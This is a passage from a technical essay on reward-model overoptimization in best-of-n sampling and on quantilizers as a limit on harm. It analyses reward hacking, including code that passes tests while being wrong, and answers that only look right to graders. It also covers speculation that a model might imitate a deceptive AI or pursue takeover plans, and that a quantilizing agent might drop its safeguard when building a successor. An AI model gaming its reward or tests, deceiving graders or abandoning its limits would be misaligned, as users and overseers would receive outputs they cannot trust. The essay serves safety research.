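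On problems like these, best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct solution outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Both scores tend to rise with more draws, so accuracy depends on which rises faster. Suppose half of a model's solutions are correct, with scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1. The wrong ones average 0 but have a standard deviation of 1.5. A solution that scores 2 is then more than twice as likely to be correct as wrong, but above a score of 3.5, wrong solutions are more common. About one draw in 125 scores that high, so with several hundred draws the winner is usually wrong.

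*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) argues that best-of-n can keep improving with more draws if correct solutions have a longer tail of high scores than wrong ones, even when very high scores are common overall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* makes a related point about the size of a proxy's errors, but the comparison here is between the score tails of correct and wrong solutions. A cap on n is useful only when the wrong solutions have the longer tail.

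### Later tests of the law

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats Gao and colleagues' result as settled and describes the rise and fall in true quality as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select answers after training. That requires further conditions, because independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy never causes a fall. In experiments since 2022, the fall has also sometimes been hard to find.

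Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They reproduced the effects of proxy size and data size. But with up to 12,500 draws (8.4 nats), they found the fall in gold score difficult to observe until they mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons to imitate human annotators, who typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time.

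Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to selection. Coste and colleagues later trained five proxies on identical data, changing only the random seed. The proxy with the highest held-out error didn't overoptimize, while others with lower errors did. The errors differed only slightly, so the finding doesn't rule out a broad relationship between error and robustness, but small differences in held-out error are a poor guide to which proxy will withstand heavy selection.

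Coste and colleagues found that when they scored each answer by the lowest of its scores from all five proxies, the gold score did not fall up to 12,500 draws, with or without the mislabelled comparisons. Averaging the five scores wasn't enough when the labels were noisy, because one proxy that badly overrates an answer can still raise the average. As with length normalization in translation, fixing the score removed much of the need for a cap on draws, at least over the range they tested.

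A more ambitious re-examination came in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the gain from selection depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, which is where Gao and colleagues' coefficients had been least tidy. They began with a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. In that model, they proved that the average gain over the base policy can't exceed:

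σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward among answers, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt.

The KL divergence, K, limits how much quality can rise, which explains why gains grow with √K at first. For best-of-1,000, K is 5.9 nats, so the limit is √(2K), or 3.4 standard deviations above average. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, so best-of-n with a perfect proxy comes close to the limit.

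The number of comparisons, M, limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others. Choosing the best of m normally distributed options gives a gain of roughly σ√(2 log m), which grows very slowly as data is added. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M.

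A formula based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the smallest proxy's results weren't enough to tell which formula was better. √(log M) fit the larger proxies' results better, by a small but statistically significant margin. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the √(log M) formula still explained about 95% or more of the variation. It also fit well even though the proof assumes normally distributed gold scores and the actual scores weren't. In all four prompts they examined closely, the scores were skewed towards low values.

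These results support the rising half of Gao and colleagues' law much more than the falling half. The bound in the new theory levels off when the data runs out but never falls. The proxy in the proof gives each answer the best estimate the comparisons allow, so its expected score equals the expected true reward, and selecting harder on it can't lower that reward. Too little data is therefore enough to explain why gains stop, but a fall also requires the reward model to use its data poorly, for example by giving confident high scores to answers unlike any in its training data.

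The reported peaks are also biased slightly upward by the winner's curse, because Aouad and colleagues chose the best n for each proxy using gold scores on the same prompts they used to report the result. A developer who needs a proxy can't measure true reward this way, and would have to set n some other way.

Another 2026 paper, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studies reward models that write out their judgements. Across 16 configurations, which differed in the sizes of the policy and the judge and in whether a reasoning ("thinking") mode was on, larger policies and larger judges both tended to reach higher peak gold scores. The paper leaves out its fits against KL divergence because it couldn't establish how some of the underlying values had been processed, so it doesn't test the law's curve. It also cautions that its set of combinations is too small to establish a universal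 scaling law.

### What a gold model leaves out

In an example that shows how imperfect a gold model can be, Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| Candidates (n) | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
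| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

As n grew from 10 to 100, the proxy's top choice changed from the correct answer, a sponge, to a tornado, which is a small example of overoptimization. But the gold model scored the pothole, chosen from 30,000 draws, above the sponge, so anyone relying on the gold scores would conclude that it was the best answer of all. Gao and colleagues note that individual questions don't follow the clean trend seen in the averages, so this example isn't typical, but it shows that heavy selection can also find answers that the gold model misjudges.

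The gold model and its proxies can also share mistakes. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, all were based on GPT-3, and the proxies learned from the gold model's choices. If they all overrate confident nonsense, selecting for it raises both scores, and quality appears to improve. The measured fall in quality is therefore probably smaller, and starts later, than the fall people would notice. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag found this kind of shared bias in learned translation metrics. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different model families, which may reduce the problem without removing it.

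Even a gold model that perfectly predicted people's choices would reproduce their errors. People can prefer an answer because it looks right. In an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to only appear to grasp a ball. Selecting on such judgements can favour answers that only look right, and an experiment that treats the judgements as the truth can't detect this. An answer key like the one for GSM8K avoids the problem, but only for questions with a definite, known answer.

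Gao and colleagues also expected to find no adversarial Goodhart, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a proxy on purpose. They warn that the scaling laws may break down for systems that can do this, and advise caution in extrapolating from the laws.

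## Can the right cap be found in advance?

If true quality rises and then falls as best-of-n draws more answers, the ideal cap is the n at the peak. A developer has to choose that number before the system goes into use. On Gao and colleagues' curve, R(d) = d(α − βd) with d = √KL, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at:

d* = α / (2β)

The gain at d* is α²/(4β). For large n, the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so the best number of draws is roughly e^(1 + d*²).

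With α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the peak is at d* = 2.5. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which best-of-n sampling reaches with about 1,400 draws.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true quality (standard deviations) | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 54% |
| 12 | 1.57 | 0.94 | 75% |
| 150 | 4.02 | 1.20 | 96% |
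| 1,400 | 6.24 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 93% |

Twelve draws give three-quarters of the peak gain, because they cover half the distance d* and the curve is steepest at the start. The formula gives 75% again past the peak, at about 3.5 million draws.

Under this formula, the best n is hard to estimate because it is very sensitive to β. Raising β from 0.2 to 0.25 lowers it from 1,400 draws to 150, because the calculation of n has d* squared inside an exponent. But a developer who used the wrong one of these two caps would still get about 95% of the possible gain, so there is little need for a precise estimate.

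That tolerance comes from the shape of the curve. Other proxies could fail more abruptly, for example if the top 0.1% of answers are worthless exploits. A developer would need some evidence about which kind of curve her proxy has.

### The hacking threshold

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study the peak without assuming a particular formula. They consider any selection method with one setting, such as n in best-of-n, where raising the setting increases both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence. Reward hacking occurs if, beyond some value of the setting, the expected true reward is lower than at that value while the proxy reward keeps rising. The largest such value is the *hacking threshold*.

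Their main theorem is that the expected true reward either rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once as the setting increases. Which happens depends on how true reward changes with rank at the top and bottom of the proxy's ranking.

| Case | True reward near the bottom of the ranking | True reward near the top | Best n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises with rank | Rises with rank | As many as the developer can afford |
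| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | The hacking threshold |
| "Reward grokking" | Falls | Rises | 1, or as many as the developer can afford |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | 1 |

The theorem assumes that the true reward is bounded, which Khalaf and colleagues justify by noting that people give ratings on finite scales. It also assumes that a higher setting consistently favours higher-ranked answers. Best-of-n meets this condition, since going from ten draws to twenty multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows with its rank. Khalaf and colleagues also replace proxy scores with ranks, which does not affect best-of-n because it uses only the order of the scores.

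As stated, though, the theorem is too strong. Suppose an answer is good if it ranks between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and bad otherwise. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer is 9% with one draw, 71% with 25, about 5% with 460, and almost 100% with 60,000. This true reward is bounded, but the chance of a good answer still rises, falls, and rises again. The proof fails because it applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with the setting.

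In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a weaker version that holds in this example. They plot average true reward against the proxy's ranking and show that the best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than this plot. If average true reward rises with rank up to some point and then falls, the best-of-n curve has a single peak, and a developer can stop at the first n where another draw doesn't help. Whether there is only one peak therefore depends on the reward model, so a developer has to check.

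### Solving for the best n

Differentiating the expected true reward of best-of-n with respect to n, and setting the result to zero, gives Khalaf and colleagues' equation for the hacking threshold:

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

Here r(u) is the average true reward of answers at rank u. The factor 1 + n log u is positive only for answers in roughly the top 1/n of the ranking. An extra draw makes these answers more likely and lower-ranked answers less likely. At the best n, the expected true reward gained from the higher-ranked answers equals the amount lost from the lower-ranked ones.

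In the toy example, true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so it climbs slowly, peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top. The equation reduces to n² = 156, or n ≈ 12.5, and twelve and thirteen draws are equally good. With true reward scaled to a maximum of 1, the average true reward is 0.19 for one draw, 0.68 for twelve and 0.32 for eighty.

HedgeTune is an algorithm for solving the equation from data. The developer collects answers that have both a proxy score and a true score, and converts the proxy scores to ranks. For any trial value of n, the program replaces the integral with a sum over these answers. It then adjusts n with a standard root-finding method until the sum is zero, and rounds to the nearest whole number. The algorithm doesn't need the language model's probabilities. With a different weighting, it also tunes two softer variants of best-of-n.

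The equation is also satisfied at the bottom of a trough. In the example with two turning points, a root-finder could return 460, which is close to the worst possible cap. Comparing the answer with n = 1 and a few other values would catch this.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on a failure they had constructed. Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. A reward model scored the summaries, and they treated its scores as the truth. Their proxy agreed with these scores except among the top 5% to 20% of summaries, depending on the run, which it ranked in reverse. They measured how often the selected summary was at least 10% better than a random one. This frequency rose and then fell as n grew, and HedgeTune located the peak. The test shows that the algorithm works when true scores are plentiful and the failure has a simple shape.

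A more realistic test used the set-up of Coste and colleagues, with 12,600 answers to each prompt in AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing language models. The proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, with either clean labels or 25% of the labels wrong. True reward sometimes peaked and then fell as n increased, even with clean labels, and the pattern was clearer with noisy labels or fewer comparisons. With some proxies, true reward fell from the start, so the best n was 1. With others, it fell or stayed flat at low and middling n and then rose.

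These runs give less reason than the theory does to think a cap can be found in advance. The same recipe produced some reward models with a peak, some with none, and some that should not have been used for selection at all. Khalaf and colleagues could tell them apart because they had gold scores for every answer.

### Resampling code until the tests pass

Programmers often use a simpler kind of search, in which a model writes solutions one at a time until one passes a set of tests. The cap is the maximum number of attempts allowed, K. A wrong solution that happens to pass is a false positive. In one example, a function that should return only the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to whole numbers, and passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

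Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how many attempts are worth making. They took 200 solutions per problem from each of several models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They accepted the first solution that passed the original tests, then used a much larger hidden set of tests to check whether it was correct. A correct solution earned 1 point, a false positive lost between 0 and 8 points, and running out of attempts scored 0. They shuffled the order of the solutions 1,000 times and averaged the results for each attempt limit K.

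When the penalty for a false positive was four times the value of a correct solution, the best K was five or fewer for all four models, even though the comparison did not penalize computation. When the false-positive penalty was high enough, the best K was zero, which means not attempting the problem.

Later attempts are worse than earlier ones, even though each is an independent draw from the same model, because problems differ in difficulty. The model usually passes easy problems on the first attempt, so the problems that remain are mostly hard, and a passing solution to a hard problem is more likely to be a fluke.

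Stroebl and colleagues model this with two types of problem, easy and hard. They estimate that 58% of problems are easy for Llama 3.1 8B, which solves easy problems 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. The probabilities below follow from these figures.

| Attempt | Chance that the search ends here with a correct solution | Chance that it ends here with a false positive |
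|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

If a false positive does as much harm as a correct solution does good, the second attempt is still worthwhile but the third isn't, so the best K is 2. If it does twice as much harm, the best K is 1, and above about five times as much, the best K is 0. Counting the computation used also lowers the cap. After several failures, nearly all the remaining problems are hard, and another attempt solves one only 13% of the time. Another attempt is then not worthwhile if its computation is valued at more than 13% of a correct solution, even if false positives do no harm.

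The best cap depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do, which a developer can't learn from data about the verifier. A hobbyist's script and a payment system could use the same model and the same tests and still need different caps. Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate how the harm of a wrong answer compares with the benefit of a right one for any real use.

Their results come from short coding problems with human-written tests that rejected no correct solutions, but model-written tests could reject some. The best K also varied between models in a way they couldn't explain. The false positive rate climbed steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B and much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so the best K for those models was much higher when mistakes carried a small penalty.

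### Calibration and its limits

Every method so far needs some access to the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues call this a main limitation of HedgeTune and suggest calibrating once with a stronger reward model or a language model as judge. Calibrating once is reasonable if the judge is too slow or expensive to score every candidate in normal use. But a judge that shares the proxy's mistakes will overestimate the cap at which true reward peaks, or miss the peak entirely.

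Calibration requires grading only the winners, since best-of-n returns nothing else. A developer could draw 64 answers to each of 500 prompts and have people grade the winners at n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, which takes at most 2,000 grades. This would reveal a large fall in true quality, but finding the exact peak takes many more grades. In the illustration with β = 0.2, best-of-150 and best-of-1,400 differ by 0.05 standard deviations. If the winners' true quality varies by one standard deviation, it would take about 3,000 grades at each cap to tell them apart.

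Gui and colleagues tested whether a cap chosen on some prompts works on others. They used public sets of 32 answers per prompt, covering maths, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following, with 65 combinations of task and learned reward model. They used half the prompts for calibration, setting a cap if the four top-ranked answers were worse than average, and measured the cap's effect on the other half. This warning sign reliably predicted where a cap would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it about as well. Harmful selection was rare and occurred only in coding, so for most of these reward models any cap below 32 would have gained nothing.

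But a test with 32 answers can't show what happens with a thousand. *Whether or Where?* proves that if two reward models behave identically except in the top fraction δ of the ranking, their best-of-n results can differ by at most about nδ times the range of the true reward. A fault in the top 0.01% is therefore almost undetectable until n reaches the thousands. In one simulation where the proxy's errors had a moderately heavy tail (very large errors were somewhat more common than under a normal distribution), true reward was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall back to that of a random answer. Gui and colleagues advise never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers in the calibration pool.

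Their theory gives some indication of whether a larger n will help. More draws keep helping if the proxy's errors are normally distributed. If the errors have an exponential tail, which makes very large errors more common, the gain levels off, and with heavier tails it disappears. A developer can look for these patterns in the scores of answers known to be bad, but they are an unreliable guide when the errors depend on answer quality. If the proxy is most erratic on bad answers, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than picking at random.

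A threshold measured in one setting may not carry over to another. In Gui and colleagues' tests on maths problems, accuracy peaked at 64 draws when a reward model called Tulu scored each answer together with its question. When Tulu scored the answers alone, accuracy peaked at 4 draws and had fallen six percentage points by 256. The answers and the reward model's weights were the same in both cases. Gao and colleagues found nearly the same peak for two sizes of policy, but the differences between Llama and Code Llama suggest that this doesn't hold in general. For robots, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that no single setting of a softer selection rule was best for both safety and task completion under every type of verifier error.

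Different prompts can also have different peaks. Suppose half of all prompts follow the curve with β = 0.2 and the other half follow one with β = 0.5, which peaks at about 6 draws. The best single cap is about 20 draws, which gives each group roughly 82% of its possible gain. A cap of 1,400, ideal for the first group, would give the second group worse answers than no selection.

### Rare disasters

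All of these methods look for the peak in average quality, which gives very little information about rare, very bad answers. Suppose one answer in a million is dangerous, and the proxy gives dangerous answers its highest scores. A service that answers a million prompts a day would return one dangerous answer a day without selection, 12 with best-of-12, and about 1,400 with best-of-1,400.

This would barely change the average. If a dangerous answer is ten standard deviations worse than a typical one, at 1,400 draws dangerous answers lower average quality by about 0.016 standard deviations, while selection raises it by 1.25. The effect would be even smaller on a five-star scale, because a dangerous answer gets the same single star as a useless one. Bounded ratings make the peak easier to analyse, but they understate the harm.

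A developer who cares about such cases could instead choose the largest n that keeps the expected number of disasters tolerable, but she would need to know how often the base policy produces them. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one answer of a kind that occurs once in a million, she would have to check about three million answers.

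## Is best-of-n a quantilizer?

A developer who can't measure how often her base policy produces a disaster can still limit the factor by which selection raises that probability. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a selection rule that does this, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) says her version ranks actions by expected utility, which corresponds to the proxy reward here.

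Best-of-n is not a quantilizer, because it returns the best of its draws, while a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the ranking. But the same limit on harm applies to both, and they are similar enough that capping n can be treated as choosing q.

### The guarantee

A q-quantilizer ranks everything the base policy might produce by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from it in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. The rule that picked at random among the ten best-rated of a hundred restaurants was a 0.1-quantilizer. With q = 1, a quantilizer follows the base policy. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the outputs the base policy can produce.

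Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy produces output a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer returns it. Outputs in the top fraction become 1/q times likelier and the rest become impossible. An output that straddles the boundary gets only part of the increase. So for every output:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the harm that output a does, which can be any number from zero upwards. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all outputs gives:

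Σ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · h(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the base policy's. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected harm of its base policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof's only assumption about h is that it is never negative, so the limit covers harms that nobody thought of when designing the proxy. It also holds however bad the proxy is.

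Taylor also proved a converse. Suppose a developer wants a rule that never multiplies expected harm by more than 1/q, whatever the harm turns out to be. If her rule makes even one output more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, it fails when that output is the only harmful one. So she has to keep every output's density ratio at or below 1/q. Within that limit, she maximizes expected proxy reward by raising the best-scoring output's probability as far as allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. They reach one when she has used up the top fraction q of the base distribution, so her rule is a quantilizer.

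The converse also explains why a quantilizer doesn't skip the top of the ranking, where exploits are most likely to be. A developer who knows that the top 0.1% are exploits should drop them. But if she knows nothing about where the harm is, dropping them lowers the proxy reward without improving the guarantee.

### The same limit for best-of-n

Best-of-n returns one of its n draws, so the harm of the returned draw can't exceed the total harm of all n draws. On average, that total is n times the base policy's expected harm. The expected harm of best-of-n is therefore at most n times that of the base policy, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

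This argument holds whatever proxy is used to choose among the n draws, and would hold even if a saboteur deliberately returned the worst one. The safety comes entirely from the limit on the number of draws, and it requires only that each draw come from the unmodified base policy. A system that revises its earlier attempts, or builds an answer by selecting each step, doesn't meet that condition.

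A 0.01-quantilizer always returns something from the top 1%, while best-of-100 does so only when at least one of its hundred draws lands there, which happens 63% of the time. Otherwise, its result falls below the top 1%. In general, the chance that best-of-n returns something from the top 1/n is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as n grows. The table compares the two rules and adds best-of-199, which matches the quantilizer's average percentile.

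| Measure | Best-of-100 | 0.01-quantilizer | Best-of-199 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible increase in any output's probability | 100 times | 100 times | 199 times |
| Chance that the returned output is in the top 1% by proxy | 63% | 100% | 86% |
| Average percentile of the returned output | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| KL divergence from the base policy (nats) | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Chance of returning a harmful output with a base rate of 0.1% that always scores highest | 9.5% | 10% | 18% |

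The average percentile is n/(n + 1) for best-of-n and 1 − 1/(2n) for the 1/n-quantilizer, so best-of-n falls short of the top by about twice as much. The quantilizer's KL divergence is log n, because it makes every output it returns exactly n times likelier. For large n, that is about one nat more than best-of-n's.

Whether best-of-n or the quantilizer looks better depends on how a developer measures distance from the base policy. The average percentile is also the chance that the selected output beats a fresh draw from the base policy, ignoring ties. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n gives essentially the best available trade-off between this win rate and KL divergence. The table is consistent with that result, since best-of-199 matches the quantilizer's win rate with 0.3 nats less divergence,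 but best-of-199 also returns the harmful output almost twice as often. KL divergence averages over everything the system returns, while the quantilizer's limit applies to each output separately. A separate limit matters most for outputs that are rare and very bad.

The last row is the worst case for both rules, because the proxy puts every harmful output at the top. Harmful outputs then make up a tenth of the top 1%, so the quantilizer returns one 10% of the time, which is its limit. Best-of-100 returns one whenever its draws include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. This is slightly below the limit because some batches contain two or more harmful outputs and best-of-100 can return only one.

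If harmful outputs scored no differently from others, both rules would return them 0.1% of the time, the same as the base policy. If the proxy ranked them all in the bottom half, the quantilizer would never return one and best-of-100 practically never would. The guarantee is only an upper bound on harm, and it becomes uninformative when q is no larger than the base policy's rate of harmful outputs. With q = 0.001, the quantilizer in this example returns only harmful outputs.

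A developer can get very close to a quantilizer by using more computation than best-of-n. She draws N outputs and picks at random among the k with the highest proxy reward. No output becomes more than N/k times likelier, and best-of-n is the case where k is one. Picking at random from the top ten of a thousand has the same limit as best-of-100 but selects an output in the top 1% about 88% of the time instead of 63%. She can also estimate the 99th-percentile score once and then draw until an output beats it, which takes a hundred draws on average and is an exact quantilizer if the estimate is exact.

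### How small should q be?

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns the guarantee into a lower bound on performance. He splits the true reward into the proxy reward and a hidden part that the designer left out of the proxy. He assumes that the base policy, in his case a set of human demonstrations, loses at most k on average through the hidden part. He reasons that a good teacher who leaves a rule out of the instructions will still follow it when demonstrating the task.

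If the hidden part can only lower the true reward, then:

expected true reward ≥ expected proxy reward of the quantilizer − k/q

The first term rises slowly as q shrinks, and the second grows in proportion to 1/q, so the floor has a peak. The table illustrates this for a base policy whose outputs have normally distributed proxy rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| q | Average proxy reward | Guaranteed true reward if k = 0.01 | Guaranteed true reward if k = 0.1 |
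|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 1.93 | −1.07 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.67 | −7.33 |

The best q is about 0.03 when k = 0.01, or roughly 40 candidates, and about 0.2 when k = 0.1, or roughly 5 candidates. A developer who believes k is 0.01 when it is really 0.1 would choose a q whose guarantee is worse than doing nothing, although the actual result could still be good if the proxy doesn't favour the hidden losses.

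Demski and Garrabrant raise this practical difficulty when they ask how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. They also illustrate well why quantilizing should work. In a big heap of apples with one rotten one, a random apple is very likely fine, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible may end up choosing only among bad apples. The example assumes a heap that is known to be mostly sound, which the theory does not provide.

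### Where the comparison with best-of-n breaks down

Taylor's proposal starts with a base distribution that someone has reason to trust, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it. In MIRI's example, a system told to cure cancer might reduce cancer rates by making people die of something else first. People hardly ever do this, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to choose it, even if it scored highly under a badly written goal.

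In best-of-n, the base policy is whichever language model the developer has, trained on text by many different people and then usually against a reward model. Nobody has checked that its ordinary outputs are safe in the sense the guarantee requires. If it already exploits the proxy, limiting how far best-of-n departs from its behaviour offers little protection.

A safe base policy may also be too narrow. Neither rule can return an answer that the base policy never produces, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a theoretical paper on selecting among a model's answers, stresses how much depends on the model's coverage of good responses. A perfect predictor of one careful person, for example, might put nearly all its probability on a single answer to each question, leaving almost no alternatives to select from.

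The limit is also only a ratio, and it is the same for typing errors as for catastrophes. If the base policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of helping someone start a pandemic, best-of-64 can raise that to about one in 16 million. Neither probability is acceptable for a widely used service.

Another gap is that selection can remove benefits. Suppose that one medical answer in a hundred mentions a dangerous drug interaction, and the reward model prefers shorter answers. Selection could remove the warning without breaking any limit on what the answers do. A developer could count a missing warning as a harm, but then the base policy is already harmful 99% of the time, so a tenfold limit rules nothing out. This is why Carey has to assume that the hidden part can't raise the true reward without limit. If it can, a quantilizer has no performance guarantee, and only following the base policy does.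 If the hidden losses have a limit and the hidden gains don't, either plain imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than anything in between.

MIRI reports a related weakness in Taylor's analysis: quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad. The base policy's expected harm is then large, and only its equally large benefits make it acceptable overall. A quantilizer can multiply the harms without keeping the benefits.

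Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, where harm may depend on the combination of many decisions. Suppose a trading program decides once a minute whether to buy or sell, its base policy sells half the time at random, and ten sell orders in a row would crash the market. Under the base policy, the chance of a crash in any ten-minute stretch is 1 in 1,024. If the proxy scores selling higher, best-of-2 at every decision sells 75% of the time, which raises the chance of a crash to 5.6%. A 0.5-quantilizer sells every time and always causes a crash. Neither rule makes any single action more than twice as likely as it is under the base policy, but the chance of a crash rises 58-fold with best-of-2 and 1,024-fold with the quantilizer.

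Selecting among complete ten-minute plans would restore the twofold limit, but the developer would have to draw and score whole plans, and her selection would affect each order much less. Limiting each decision is enough when harms only add up, as when each bad trade loses a little money. But she would need to know beforehand that the harms don't interact, which is hard to know about harms she hasn't identified.

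Finally, q is meant to express a judgement about acceptable risk, but developers mostly choose n for other reasons. OpenAI lists reliable performance and simple mathematics as the attractions of best-of-n. Viewed as a quantilizer, the best-of-64 version of WebGPT could make any harmful behaviour of its base policy up to 64 times more common. That may have been acceptable for a system that answers questions, but the limit followed from a number picked for performance. Developers can also raise n as computing gets cheaper without deciding to accept more risk.

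### Does quantilizing add anything to a language model?

Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the most direct doubt in the forum literature. It considers a language model prompted to write what a good and capable person would do, with best-of-n selection on top. A single sample from the base policy is very unlikely to be a plan to take over the world or a solution to quantum chemistry, and drawing more samples makes both more likely. The model might imitate a more capable biologist who has never existed, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist, instead of a living biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

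He also thinks best-of-n is a poor use of computation. A hundred draws give about 6.6 bits of selection, which is like halving the set of possible answers 6.6 times, and a thousand give about 10. Each further bit requires twice as many draws, so he expects developers to get more from training a bigger model for longer.

The first of these arguments is correct for the worst case. Suppose that one answer in 50 solves the user's problem and one in a million is disastrous. Without selection, the system produces 20,000 solutions for each disaster. Best-of-100 raises the rate of solutions to 87%, but if disasters always score highest, it also raises their rate to almost one in 10,000, which leaves only about 8,700 solutions per disaster. If disasters instead score like typical answers, their rate stays at one in a million and there are about 870,000 solutions for each. The steepness of Jermyn's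 trade-off between power and danger therefore depends on how highly the proxy scores disasters. The quantilizer's guarantee holds for every proxy, so it doesn't determine how steep the trade-off is for a particular one.

One commenter replied to Jermyn that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that optimize directly, not to make generative models safer. The commenter limited this claim to cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering, and argued that the loss of safety from filtering probably matters less than the chance that the distribution was never safe. This seems a fair account of the theory, and it implies that quantilizers are most useful for tasks the base policy already does well a few percent of the time.

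The commenter also suggested saving computation by training a second model on the filtered answers, instead of drawing many answers at each use. But the new model would have no guarantee, because training doesn't prevent it from producing some outputs far more often than 1/q times the base rate.

Anyone with a language model and a reward model can build a quantilizer that applies a small amount of selection, by drawing a thousand answers and choosing at random from the ten with the highest reward. LessWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical, buildable design, and an author replying to a reader in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls how to train one an open problem. Both are too pessimistic about small amounts of selection. They are right about the harder problem of getting strong selection without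 drawing an enormous number of samples, and right that nobody knows how to get a trustworthy base policy.

Researchers also disagree about what a quantilizer would do if it could build other agents. Building a maximizer is an excellent way to get a high score, so an agent that accepts any good enough plan might do it. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid this as long as its base distribution gives such delegation a very low probability. Demski and Garrabrant object that a quantilizer still has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds a successor. Both claims can be true, because a quantilizer can be unlikely to drop the rule in one decision without having any special reason to keep it. The chance that it drops the rule also grows over many decisions.

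### What the experiments found

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that move between states, some of which report a false reward. They proved that an ordinary reward-maximizing agent can end up with nearly the worst possible result, as can an agent that treats the reported reward only as evidence about the true reward. Their quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose reported reward is above a threshold, and stays there.

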